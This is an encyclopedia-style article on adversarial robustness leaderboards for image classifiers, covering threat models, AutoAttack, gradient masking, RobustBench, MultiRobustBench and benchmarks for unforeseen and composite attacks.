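# Leaderboards for robustness against multiple and unforeseen attacks

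## Adversarial attacks and leaderboards built on one attack type

Robustness leaderboards are public tables that rank machine-learning models by how well they perform when someone deliberately alters their inputs to make them fail. They began in research on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes such as "cat" or "truck". The standard example, RobustBench, tests each model against one kind of alteration at one strength. MultiRobustBench, released in 2023, combines results over many kinds to address a weakness in the single-attack approach.

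### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would still give the original answer. For example, a classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a cat may call it a frog, often with high confidence, after changes too small to notice. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) define this formally in *RobustBench*. Let x be an image, y its correct class and f(x) a list of scores, one per class, where the classifier picks the class with the highest score. The attacker looks for a change δ, from a set Δ of permitted changes, such that the highest score in f(x + δ) belongs to a class other than y.

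If Δ did not limit the attacker's changes, the attacker could replace the input with a picture of a frog. Researchers therefore begin with a threat model, which states what the attacker may do to an input and what the attacker knows about the model. *Position Paper* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the permitted changes by attack type, which is one family of changes, and attack strength, usually written ε, which limits their size.

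For the most studied attack types, researchers use an ℓp norm to measure how much the attacker changes an image. A computer stores an image as a long list of numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose an image has only three numbers, and the attacker changes them by +0.03, −0.04 and 0.

- The ℓ1 size adds up the changes, ignoring their signs: 0.03 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.07.
- The ℓ2 size is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
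- The ℓ∞ size is the largest single change: 0.04.

On real images, a change can be small by one of these measures and large by the other. Each image in CIFAR-10, the collection of small colour photographs used in most of this research, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. The usual ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, or about 0.031, so each number may move by at most eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. An attacker who moves every number by that full amount produces a change with an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Changing a single number by 0.5 just meets the ℓ2 limit but is about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. Many harmless-looking changes exceed both limits. For example, shifting a picture sideways by one pixel changes the numbers a lot wherever there is a sharp edge, though a viewer would hardly notice.

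*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) gives the usual division of attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's internals and can calculate which way to nudge each pixel. A black-box attacker typically sees only the model's outputs. In a transfer attack, a black-box attacker builds adversarial examples on their own model and hopes they also fool the target. White-box attacks are generally the harder test. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), a defended CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against black-box and transfer attacks.

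### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Those percentages are robust accuracies, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. Ideally the figure would count the images for which no permitted change causes a misclassification. But computing that is intractable in general, and for ℓp limits it is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, as Croce and colleagues note. So testers run an attack and count the images on which it fails. Because the attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

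The defense that has lasted best is adversarial training: attack the model while it is learning, and train it on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of 𝔼 [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, L is the loss (a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse), S is the set of permitted changes, and 𝔼 is the average over images and their labels. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the change to each image that raises the loss most, while the trainer solves the outer minimum by finding parameters that keep the average loss low under those changes.

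Attackers solve the inner problem using the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, and whenever a step leaves the permitted set, it moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. The loss has many separate peaks, so PGD might not find anything close to the worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five example images and found that the peaks it reached all had similar heights. They conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would find much higher peaks.

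The formula covers only the changes in S. A model that solves it perfectly for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 has low loss on those changes, but the training objective doesn't include any others.

### Why early defenses looked stronger than they were

PGD uses the gradient to search for adversarial examples. If a defense makes the gradient zero or erratic, PGD fails even though the adversarial examples still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking, or gradient obfuscation. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) recounts two well-known cases. Carlini and Wagner defeated an early defense called defensive distillation with a better-optimised attack, and Athalye and colleagues later broke seven defenses from a single conference, ICLR 2018.

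Masking can happen without any intent to deceive. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace one form of it to rounding. A classifier turns its scores into probabilities, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the right class. In the gradient of that loss, the right class's term is proportional to its probability minus one, and each wrong class's term is proportional to its own probability. If a two-class model scores the right class 110 higher than the wrong one, the wrong class has a probability of around 10⁻⁴⁸, too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The computer stores 0 for the wrong class and 1 for the right one, so every term of the gradient vanishes and PGD has no gradient to follow. Dividing both scores by 100 shrinks the lead to 1.1 and raises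 the wrong class's probability to about 25%. This restores the gradient without changing the model's decision on any image.

Croce and Hein examined a published CIFAR-10 defense. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, so PGD was useless against it. Dividing the classifier's scores by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. They also blamed PGD's fixed step size, which the tester has to choose and which strongly affects the result. Guidelines for careful testing already existed, but papers that tried to follow them still misjudged robustness.

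Their remedy was AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks with no settings for the tester to choose:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss begins with large steps. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if its best result has stopped improving, and it then resumes from the best point so far.
- A second Auto-PGD uses a loss built as a ratio of differences between scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so the rounding problem above goes away.
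- FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the model's answer.
- Square Attack is a black-box attack that makes random changes over 5,000 queries and keeps whatever helps. It uses no gradients, so masking them does not stop it.

The attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers this way. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

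The mixture matters because different defenses withstand different attacks. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), one face classifier kept 88.8% accuracy against Square Attack alone, but only 0.9% against Auto-PGD and 0% against the full mixture. Square Attack was more useful against a defense by Xiao and colleagues, who had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack cut that to 18.50%, with Square Attack removing more than ten points after the gradient-based attacks had run. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack can therefore overestimate robustness too, and its designers recommend it only as the minimum test for a new defense.

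AutoAttack's four attacks use different search methods, but they all search the same set of permitted changes. Because the attack type and strength stay fixed, this variety doesn't help judge a model against a different type of attack.

### RobustBench

RobustBench turned this test into a standing leaderboard in 2020, and AutoAttack remains its standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). It assumes a white-box attacker and keeps a separate board for each combination of dataset and threat model. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 defended models on four of these boards:

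| Dataset | Attack type and strength | Defended models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 |

Some leaderboards also cover common corruptions, meaning image damage that can occur naturally, without an attacker. They score a model by its average accuracy across types and severities of damage.

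Each leaderboard uses a fixed attack strength. The maintainers chose limits already established in the literature, small enough that the correct label for an image should stay the same. Rankings differ between leaderboards. The top RobustBench entry on CIFAR-100, with 42.66% robust accuracy, uses a training method that ranks only fifth on CIFAR-10.

Croce and colleagues deliberately kept attack types apart, so that each board matched the threat model its entries had trained on. They criticize an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, partly for testing defenses under threat models other than the ones used in training. This makes some sense, because if a team claims robustness only to ℓ∞ changes, a failure under some other attack doesn't refute the claim. The maintainers also restrict the kinds of model that may enter, to exclude defenses that mainly make standard attacks fail. They offer more than 80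 of the models for download through a public collection, the Model Zoo, so that anyone with a new attack can try it on many defenses at once.

Each entry on an ℓp board has three main figures: standard (or clean) accuracy on unaltered images, robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure that any attack has produced. The board ranks entries by the last figure, and this affects which model comes first on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ board. In July 2026 Bunzel named MeanSparse, an entry by Amini and colleagues, as the most robust model there, based on its AutoAttack score of 75.28%. RobustBench ranks it second, behind a model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

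| Rank | CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ entry | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 79 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| 99 | Undefended model | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

MeanSparse is a component that its designers added to the Bartoldson model. It seems to raise accuracy under AutoAttack by about 1.5 points. An attack adapted to get gradients through the component removes that gain and a little more, as one would expect if the component were masking gradients.

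None of the 98 defended models in Bunzel's count dates from after 2024. The leaderboard's top score has still risen a fair amount since Croce and colleagues described it, when the leading model scored 66.56%. The defended models' accuracy on clean images averages 12 points below that of the best undefended classifier, and about 7.6 points below that of undefended models with the same or a similar architecture.

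### What happens under another attack type

Real attackers can use attack types that a defender did not train for. Dai and colleagues make this their central complaint in a 2024 position paper, arguing that testing a defense only on its own attack type gives a false sense of security. In their example, a model trained against ℓ2 changes of size 0.5 had 66.65% robust accuracy under those changes but, as they report it, 0.76% under spatial attacks, which bend an image slightly by moving its pixels.

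The numbers come from Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, which tested a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, trained on CIFAR-10. In the paper, the 0.76% is the share of images the model classified correctly under both the ℓ2 attack and the spatial attack. Accuracy under the spatial attack alone could therefore be higher, but it can be at most 22.6%, given the other figures and the model's 88.49% accuracy on unaltered images.

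*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports the two attacks separately and finds a similar collapse. A model trained on ℓ2 attacks scored 83.95% under ℓ2 attacks but 5.27% under spatial ones. A model trained on spatial attacks scored 69.81% under spatial attacks and 77.58% under ℓ2 attacks, but was weak against ℓ∞ attacks, scoring 1.45%.

Some new attack types do much less damage. When Dai and colleagues added a recolouring attack to the ℓ2 attack in their 2022 tests, the model's accuracy fell only from 66.65% to 66.52%. They also trained a second ResNet-18 with a penalty on how much its outputs varied across the permitted ℓ2 changes. Under ℓ2 attacks it scored 67.38%, less than a point above the first model, so an ℓ2 leaderboard would place the two close together. Under the ℓ2 and spatial attacks together, it scored 34.40%, compared with 0.76%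 for the first model.

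## What makes an attack unforeseen

Researchers call an attack unforeseen when the defender did not prepare the model for it, as with the spatial attack on the ℓ2-trained models. The term goes back to a 2019 paper by Kang and colleagues, who tested models trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks against artificial snow, fog and other distortions. Dai and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that nobody had defined it formally. Some researchers meant any attack left out of training, while others meant attacks stronger than those used in training. The choice of meaning affects how impressive a good score against "unforeseen" attacks is.

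### The adversarial game

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, describe the problem as a game between a defender and an attacker. An attack in this game is a function. It takes an image, its correct label and a model, and returns whichever permitted alteration raises the model's loss most. A different strength permits different alterations, so one attack type at two strengths counts as two attacks. The game has three steps:

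1. The environment, which stands for everything outside the defender's control, fixes the set K of attacks that can occur in the test. It also fixes the defender's knowledge set, K_learner, and a threshold γ.
2. The defender chooses a learning algorithm and produces a model h from the training data, using information only about attacks in K_learner.
3. The defender wins if err(h; K) / min over h* of err(h*; K) ≤ γ. Otherwise the attacker wins.

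Here err(h; K) is the model's error over all attacks in K, and the denominator is the lowest error any permitted model could reach. If the lowest error is 40% and γ is 1.25, the defender wins with an error of 50% or less. Dividing by the lowest achievable error allows for attacks so strong that no model resists them well. Nobody knows the true minimum for neural networks, so a real benchmark has to use an estimate.

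The game also leaves open how to combine the errors under different attacks. A defender who knows how often the attacker will use each attack can take a weighted average, while a more cautious defender takes the largest error. For example, a model with errors of 30% under ℓ2 attacks and 98% under spatial attacks has an equally weighted average error of 64% but a worst-case error of 98%. The environment can also set a separate threshold for each attack and require the defender to meet them all.

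### Full, partial and no knowledge

An unforeseen attack belongs to K but not to K_learner. The defender has full knowledge if the two sets are identical, partial knowledge if they overlap without being identical, and no knowledge if they share nothing. Dai and colleagues illustrate the last case with a defender who prepares for imperceptible changes but faces an attacker who pastes a visible patch onto the image. They consider partial knowledge the most realistic setting for image classification, because attackers can use published attacks as well as new ones.

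They classify training on a union of ℓp attacks, which Tramèr and Boneh proposed in 2019, as a full-knowledge defense. For each training image, the trainer generates an adversarial example with every attack in the set, then adjusts the model to reduce either the average or the highest loss across these examples. The designers test the model on the same attacks.

Perceptual adversarial training is their example of partial knowledge. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) replaces the ℓp norm with LPIPS, a distance that tracks how different two images look to people. To compute it, one feeds both images into a neural network, rescales the activations at each layer, and takes the straight-line distance between the resulting lists of numbers. Training follows the usual min-max formula, except that the attacker may use any image within a set LPIPS distance of the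 original.

The only method listed under "no knowledge" is manifold regularization, a 2020 method by Jin and Rinard that uses no adversarial examples. Training adds random noise to images and penalizes the model if the noise changes which of its internal units are active. A second penalty limits how quickly the outputs change with the input. When Laidlaw and colleagues tested such a model on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 36.8% under ℓ∞ attacks and 28.4% under spatial attacks, compared with 49.0% and 4.8% for a model trained on ℓ∞ attacks. The regularized model was less accurate on clean images, scoring 72.1% compared with 86.8% for the ℓ∞-trained model.

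A defense can change class when the test changes. A model trained on three ℓp attacks has full knowledge if the test uses the same three. On MultiRobustBench it has only partial knowledge, because the test includes six other attack types and higher attack strengths. None of the 16 models on the original leaderboard had trained on every attack in the test.

### Counting the attacks a defense has seen

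MultiRobustBench reports a "% attacks seen" for each entry. It tests nine attack types at twenty strengths each, plus a condition with no attack, for a total of 181 conditions. For another of the leaderboard's metrics, Dai and colleagues count a tested strength as known if it is no higher than the strength used in training, and they also count the no-attack condition as known. The published "% attacks seen" figures match this rule.

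The tested ℓ2 strengths rise to 2.5 in steps of 0.125. Training at 0.5 therefore covers four of them: 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5. Adding the no-attack condition gives 5 out of 181, or 2.76%. The count for a model trained on the union of three norms works the same way:

| Attack type | Training strength | Tested strengths covered | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 2000/255 (about 7.84) | 1.5, 3, 4.5, 6, 7.5 | 5 |
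| ℓ2 | 128/255 (about 0.502) | 0.125, 0.25, 0.375, 0.5 | 4 |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 (about 0.031) | 0.005, 0.01, 0.015, 0.02, 0.025, 0.03 | 6 |
| No attack | | | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 of 181 (8.84%) |

The perceptually trained models on the leaderboard used an LPIPS distance of 1, while the highest distance tested was 0.5. They get credit for all twenty LPIPS attacks and the no-attack condition, or 21 out of 181 (11.60%). Manifold regularization gets credit only for the no-attack condition (0.55%).

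These percentages depend on the range of strengths the maintainers chose. If they had spread the twenty ℓ2 strengths between 0 and 0.5, the same ℓ2-trained model would have seen 11.60% of the attacks instead of 2.76%. The percentages also don't measure how unfamiliar the remaining attacks are. Of the 165 attacks that the three-norm models have not seen, 45 are stronger ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and the other 120 belong to new types.

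### Borderline cases

Dai and colleagues give an example of a mismatch in knowledge in which the defender trains on ℓ2 changes of up to 0.50 and the attacker uses changes of up to 0.51. The attack is unforeseen by their definition, but it would surprise almost no one, and a sound defense should lose very little accuracy. They handle such cases with a separate metric, the stability constant, which measures how sharply accuracy changes between a known attack and one of similar difficulty.

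Conversely, an attack can count as unseen even if it allows no changes beyond those allowed in training. An ℓ∞ attack of strength 0.005 changes each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by at most 0.005, so the ℓ2 size of the change is at most 0.005 × √3072, or about 0.28. These changes all fall within the ℓ2 limit of 0.5, so a model trained at that limit was trained to withstand all of them, yet the 2.76% figure excludes this attack.

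The 2022 definition by Dai and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing the changes permitted in training with those the attack permits. An attack is foreseen if training permitted every change that the attack permits, and unforeseen if the attack permits all the training changes and more. This makes the weak ℓ∞ attack foreseen and the ℓ2 attack at 0.51 unforeseen. A spatial attack on its own is neither, because it permits some changes that ℓ2 training does not and forbids some that ℓ2 training permits, so the 2022 tests combined it with the training attack. In the first version of their 2024 position paper, Dai and colleagues loosened the rule to count an attack as unforeseen if it permits any change the defender doesn't know about, which makes the spatial attack unforeseen on its own.

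Overlap between attacks matters a lot for perceptual training. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best perceptually trained model of Laidlaw and colleagues withstood all five test attacks on 32.5% of images "without training against any of them", compared with 12.3% for an ℓ2-trained model. Nearly every image that an ℓ2 or spatial attack could break was also vulnerable to the perceptual attack. Dai and colleagues objected in 2022 that the perceptual attack was the strongest one tested and included a large portion of the others. If so, the model had already trained on many of the changes described as unseen.

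The overlap in vulnerable images doesn't prove this, because two attacks can break the same image with different alterations. But Laidlaw and colleagues also found that all five attacks produced images at similar LPIPS distances from the originals, which supports the objection. Their method still did well on CIFAR-10, where one perceptually trained model scored 64.5% under the spatial attack, compared with 53.9% for a model trained on that attack. This is good evidence for training on a broad set of changes, but weaker evidence about robustness to changes outside that set.

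Laidlaw and Feizi had invented the recolouring attack in 2019, so they knew about it, but they didn't train their perceptual models on it. Under the 2023 definition, an attack belongs in the knowledge set only if the defender used information about it to select the model, so awareness alone is not enough. The recolouring attack therefore remains unforeseen as long as results under it played no part in the design, but outsiders can rarely check this.

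A single training setting can greatly change accuracy under an attack left out of training. In 2022 Dai and colleagues also applied their penalty on varying outputs to perceptual training. With a training distance of 0.5, doubling the penalty strength from 0.05 to 0.1 raised accuracy under the spatial attack from 9.4% to 44.9% and lowered accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks from 34.9% to 31.4%. Neither model was trained on the spatial attack, but a designer who chose the second setting for its spatial score would have used information about that attack.

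The same reasoning applies to someone who trains ten models, scores them all on the leaderboard's public attacks and submits the best. In the conference slides for the 2023 paper, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues mention queries as a way to get information about an attack, and allow them only for attacks in the knowledge set. The submitter's knowledge set would therefore have to contain all 180 attacks, which is full knowledge. The "% attacks seen" figure would stay at 2.76% for an ℓ2-trained model, because it depends only on the training attacks.

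An attack can be unforeseen in three senses. The trainer may have left it out of the model's training, the designers may have used no information about it when they chose the model, or nobody may have thought of it yet. The leaderboard's figures cover only the first sense. For the second, readers usually have to rely on the designers' account, although dates sometimes settle the question. Mądry and colleagues published their training method in 2017, so they could not have tuned it against a recolouring attack from 2019. A fixed public list of attacks cannot test a new model in the third sense.

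### Knowledge that grows over time

In *Position*, a revised version of their position paper, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) make the definition depend on time, so an unforeseen attack can later become a known one. They give the attacker and the defender separate knowledge sets, both of which can grow after the defender deploys a model. When researchers publish a new attack, it enters both sets. An attack that an adversary discovers privately enters only the attacker's set, and one that a company's security team finds enters only the defender's.

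Their motive is pessimism about fixed models. On its worst attack, the best defense on MultiRobustBench reached just 3.30% of the accuracy of a model trained on that attack. So they ask defenders to update their models as new attacks appear, a goal they call continual adaptive robustness. The defender has to satisfy these conditions:

- The error on unaltered images never exceeds a limit δ_c.
- The error under attack stays below a loose limit δ_u while the attacker has an attack that the defender doesn't know, and for a grace period Δt after the defender learns of a new one.
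- At all other times, the error under attack stays below a stricter limit δ_k.

Speed matters under these rules because if retraining takes a week, an attacker who reads about a new attack on the day of publication has a week to use it against the old model. The rules also give the defender a full description of each new attack, which is a generous assumption. In a harder version, which Dai and colleagues call adversarial resilience, the defender sees only the altered images that arrive after deployment, without their correct labels or the originals. An attacker could also send misleading images to corrupt the update.

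The 2025 paper *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* presents the first defense designed for continual adaptive robustness. Its designers add a penalty on how far an attack can move the model's output scores away from their values on the clean image. The reasoning comes from a bound that holds with high probability:

difference in loss between two attacks ≤ M × average of (d₁ + d₂) + D

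For each image, d₁ and d₂ are the furthest that the first and second attacks can move the scores. M limits how fast the loss changes with the scores, and D accounts for the error in estimating the average from a finite sample. A defender who knows only the first attack can reduce d₁ directly but cannot measure d₂. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee anything about an unforeseen attack, and the evidence for the penalty comes from experiments.

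In the main experiment, a CIFAR-10 model starts with ℓ2 attacks and then meets spatial, ℓ∞ and recolouring attacks one at a time. After each arrival, the researchers fine-tune it for ten passes through the training data. The first two stages went as follows, with fine-tuning on the spatial attack alone:

| Stage | Penalty | Accuracy under ℓ2 | Accuracy under spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ℓ2 | No | 69.70% | 2.08% |
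| Trained on ℓ2 | Yes | 69.84% | 48.23% |
| Fine-tuned on spatial | No | 45.45% | 54.50% |
| Fine-tuned on spatial | Yes | 62.22% | 61.50% |

The penalty helped before the spatial attack became known, and afterwards it reduced how much ℓ2 robustness the model lost. With a variant that also revisits earlier attacks, the final model withstood all four attacks on 34.92% of images after a total of 26.9 hours of training. The best model trained from scratch on all four reached 37.44% but took 61.1 hours. On the two other datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette (ten classes from ImageNet), training from scratch worked better than fine-tuning.

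The sequence only simulates the discovery of new attacks. All four attacks were public by 2019, and the researchers knew them when they designed the penalty. The 48.23% is therefore a result for an attack that was new only to the model.

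## Which attacks the leaderboards cover

MultiRobustBench also relies on attacks that were already public. Dai and colleagues note that there are infinitely many ways to alter an image without changing its correct class, so a leaderboard has to choose some. They took nine attack types from earlier papers and used twenty evenly spaced strengths for each.

### The nine ranked types

| Attack type | What the attacker changes | Highest strength | Step |
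|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Pixel values (limit on the sum of the changes) | 30 | 1.5 |
| ℓ2 | Pixel values (limit on the straight-line distance) | 2.5 | 0.125 |
| ℓ∞ | Pixel values (limit on the largest change) | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| ℓ1 JPEG | Values in the JPEG encoding (limit on the sum) | 20 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ JPEG | Values in the JPEG encoding (limit on the largest) | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| StAdv | Positions of individual pixels | 0.1 | 0.005 |
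| Elastic | Positions of pixels, smoothed across neighbours | 1 | 0.05 |
| ReColor | Colours | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| LPIPS | Anything within a perceptual distance | 0.5 | 0.025 |

The strengths have different units, so they can't be compared between rows. Many are far above the usual limits. The strongest ℓ∞ attack allows changes of about 25/255, three times the RobustBench limit for CIFAR-10, and the strongest ℓ2 attack allows changes five times the usual limit of 0.5.

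The elastic and JPEG attacks come from *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019). A JPEG file stores each small patch of an image as a mixture of wave patterns. In the JPEG attack, the attacker changes the amounts of these patterns and converts the result back to pixels, so changing one pattern alters the whole patch.

StAdv is the spatial attack from the experiments described earlier. The attacker chooses a small displacement for every pixel, with a penalty for moving neighbouring pixels differently. In the elastic attack, the attacker chooses displacements up to the strength limit and then blurs them so that neighbouring pixels move together. At the highest strength, pixels move by at most about one position in each direction.

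ReColor works like StAdv but changes colours. The attacker picks a rule that replaces each colour with a similar one, and is penalised for treating neighbouring pixels differently. For LPIPS, Dai and colleagues run two search methods and count an image as robust only if both fail.

### One search for twenty strengths

For each image and attack type, Dai and colleagues use a binary search to find the lowest of twenty strengths at which the model gets the image wrong. The search starts near the middle of the range and moves to weaker attacks if the attack succeeds, or to stronger ones if it fails. Five tests are enough to find that strength or to determine that the attack fails at all twenty. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the nine attack types need at most 450,000 attacks on single images, compared with 1.8 million for running all 180 attacks on every image.

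These thresholds give the accuracy at every strength. Suppose five images first fail under ℓ2 attacks as follows:

- One fails at 0.25.
- Two fail at 0.625.
- One fails at 1.5.
- One survives even at 2.5.

At a strength of 0.5, the model still classifies four of the five images correctly, so robust accuracy is 80%. At 0.625 it drops to 40%, and from 1.5 upwards it is 20%.

The shortcut assumes that an image that fails at one strength also fails at every higher one. This holds for a perfect attack, since a higher limit permits all the changes that a lower one does, but real attacks sometimes miss adversarial examples that exist. If the attack at 1.25 misses one, the search moves on to stronger attacks and never tries the weaker ones. The model is then counted as surviving the first ten strengths, even if an attack at 0.5 would have worked.

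Testing still takes a lot of computation, and Dai and colleagues saved time in other ways. For the 60 ℓp attacks they use only two of AutoAttack's four components, FAB and the version of Auto-PGD that aims at particular wrong classes. This leaves out Square Attack, the only component that doesn't need gradients. The StAdv and ReColor attacks get 20 optimisation steps each, and the LPIPS attacks get 40. For their own experiments on network size and training data, Dai and colleagues used even less computation for the ℓp tests, so those scores aren't comparable with the leaderboard's.

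Dai and colleagues say that the leaderboard covers only CIFAR-10 because of the computation required, and that very large models are also hard to include. A standard ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. The MultiRobustBench website still lists the same nine attack types and one dataset, though it invites people to contribute new attacks. Each new type also needs reference accuracies, for which they train three small networks at each of twenty attack strengths, or 60 networks per type.

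### Attacks outside the ranking

The website also reports results for nine kinds of change that don't count towards the ranking:

- Snow, fog and Gabor noise (a striped texture) cover parts of the image.
- Affine warps shift, rotate, stretch or slant the whole image, and perspective warps also tilt it.
- Changes of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast apply equally to every pixel.

Dai and colleagues left out snow, fog and Gabor noise because they judged that only the elastic and JPEG attacks by Kang and colleagues suited CIFAR-10. They excluded the warps and the global colour changes because these are much weaker than StAdv and ReColor. Their weakness makes sense because the attacker controls so little. An affine warp has six adjustable numbers and a brightness change has one, whereas StAdv has two for each pixel, or 2,048 on a CIFAR-10 image.

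But a weaker attack can still make changes that a stronger one can't. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image by ten degrees moves its corners by almost four pixels, much farther than the elastic attack allows. A model could therefore do well on both ranked spatial attacks and still misclassify rotated images. Global colour changes can also greatly reduce accuracy if the limits are loose enough. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) describes an early result by Hosseini and Poovendran, in which random shifts in hue and saturation cut a network's accuracy by up to 88%.

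The leaderboard is meant to cover imperceptible attacks, so it excludes visible patches. It also has no ℓ0 attacks, which limit how many pixels or values the attacker changes but not by how much. Each attack starts from the original image, so the leaderboard never tests two types of change together.

### Attacks applied in sequence

*CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark for such combinations. It uses six components, which are hue, saturation, rotation, brightness, contrast and ℓ∞ noise, and each has one strength range. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) gives the ranges for CIFAR-10. Rotation can go up to ten degrees either way, brightness can change by up to 0.2, contrast and saturation can vary between 0.7 and 1.3 times their original values, and ℓ∞ noise has the usual limit of 8/255. Hue can change to any value,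 so the change can be easy to see.

A model can resist two attacks separately and fail when an attacker applies both. Suppose a model misclassifies an image when a certain pixel, originally at 0.5, exceeds 0.9. The brightness attack can add 0.2, and a simplified contrast attack can multiply the value by 1.3. Either attack alone leaves the pixel below 0.9, but brightness followed by contrast raises it to 0.91.

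| Attack | Pixel value | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness only | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.70 | Correct |
| Contrast only | 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65 | Correct |
| Contrast, then brightness | 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.2 = 0.85 | Correct |
| Brightness, then contrast | (0.5 + 0.2) × 1.3 = 0.91 | Wrong |

The model withstands each attack alone, so the image counts towards the model's union accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under every attack in the set. It also withstands one of the two sequences. Six components used once each can be applied in 720 orders, so Hsiung and colleagues search for a harmful order automatically and use projected gradient descent to choose the size of each change.

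If the attacker can set any component to zero, a sequence includes each single attack as a special case, so accuracy under a perfect composite attack cannot exceed union accuracy on the same components. Dai and colleagues still doubt that CARBEN is very informative about robustness to multiple attacks, because five of its six components are weak and it tests each at only one strength. Their criticism of the components is fair, but MultiRobustBench does not test sequences of its own stronger attacks.

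### How ImageNet-UA differs

Like MultiRobustBench, ImageNet-UA (Kang et al., 2019) tests each attack separately, but it includes visible changes. In the snow attack, for example, the attacker adjusts the intensity and direction of artificial snowflakes. Light snow adjusted this way exposed errors better than heavy random snow.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark in a 2023 revision of the same paper. They provide nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new, and score models on a core set of eight: JPEG, elastic, snow, Gabor, wood (overlaid rings like wood grain), glitch (horizontal bars with shifted colours), kaleidoscope (coloured polygons) and pixel (coarse blocks). Designers can tune their defenses on the other eleven, which keeps the core set for testing. The main score uses the middle of three attack strengths. Human viewers took part in a study to check that the images kept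 their meaning.

| Benchmark | Types | Strengths per type | Datasets | How it combines attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRobustBench | 9 | 20 | CIFAR-10 | Separately, then average or worst case |
| ImageNet-UA (2019) | 6 | 6 | 100-class ImageNet, CIFAR-10 | Separately, then average |
| ImageNet-UA (2023) | 8 | 3 | ImageNet, CIFAR-10 | Separately, then average |
| CARBEN | 6 | 1 | CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers), ImageNet | In sequence, in a harmful order |

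OODRobustBench, released in 2024, tests models on six threat models outside their training, along with 23 natural shifts in the images themselves.

### How the choice of attacks affects the average

MultiRobustBench's average gives all 181 conditions the same weight. A family of similar attacks therefore counts for more if the designers include more versions of it.

| Family | Types | Share of the average |
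|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise and its relatives | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞, ℓ1 JPEG, ℓ∞ JPEG | 55.2% |
| Spatial | StAdv, elastic | 22.1% |
| Colour | ReColor | 11.0% |
| Perceptual distance | LPIPS | 11.0% |
| No attack | | 0.6% |

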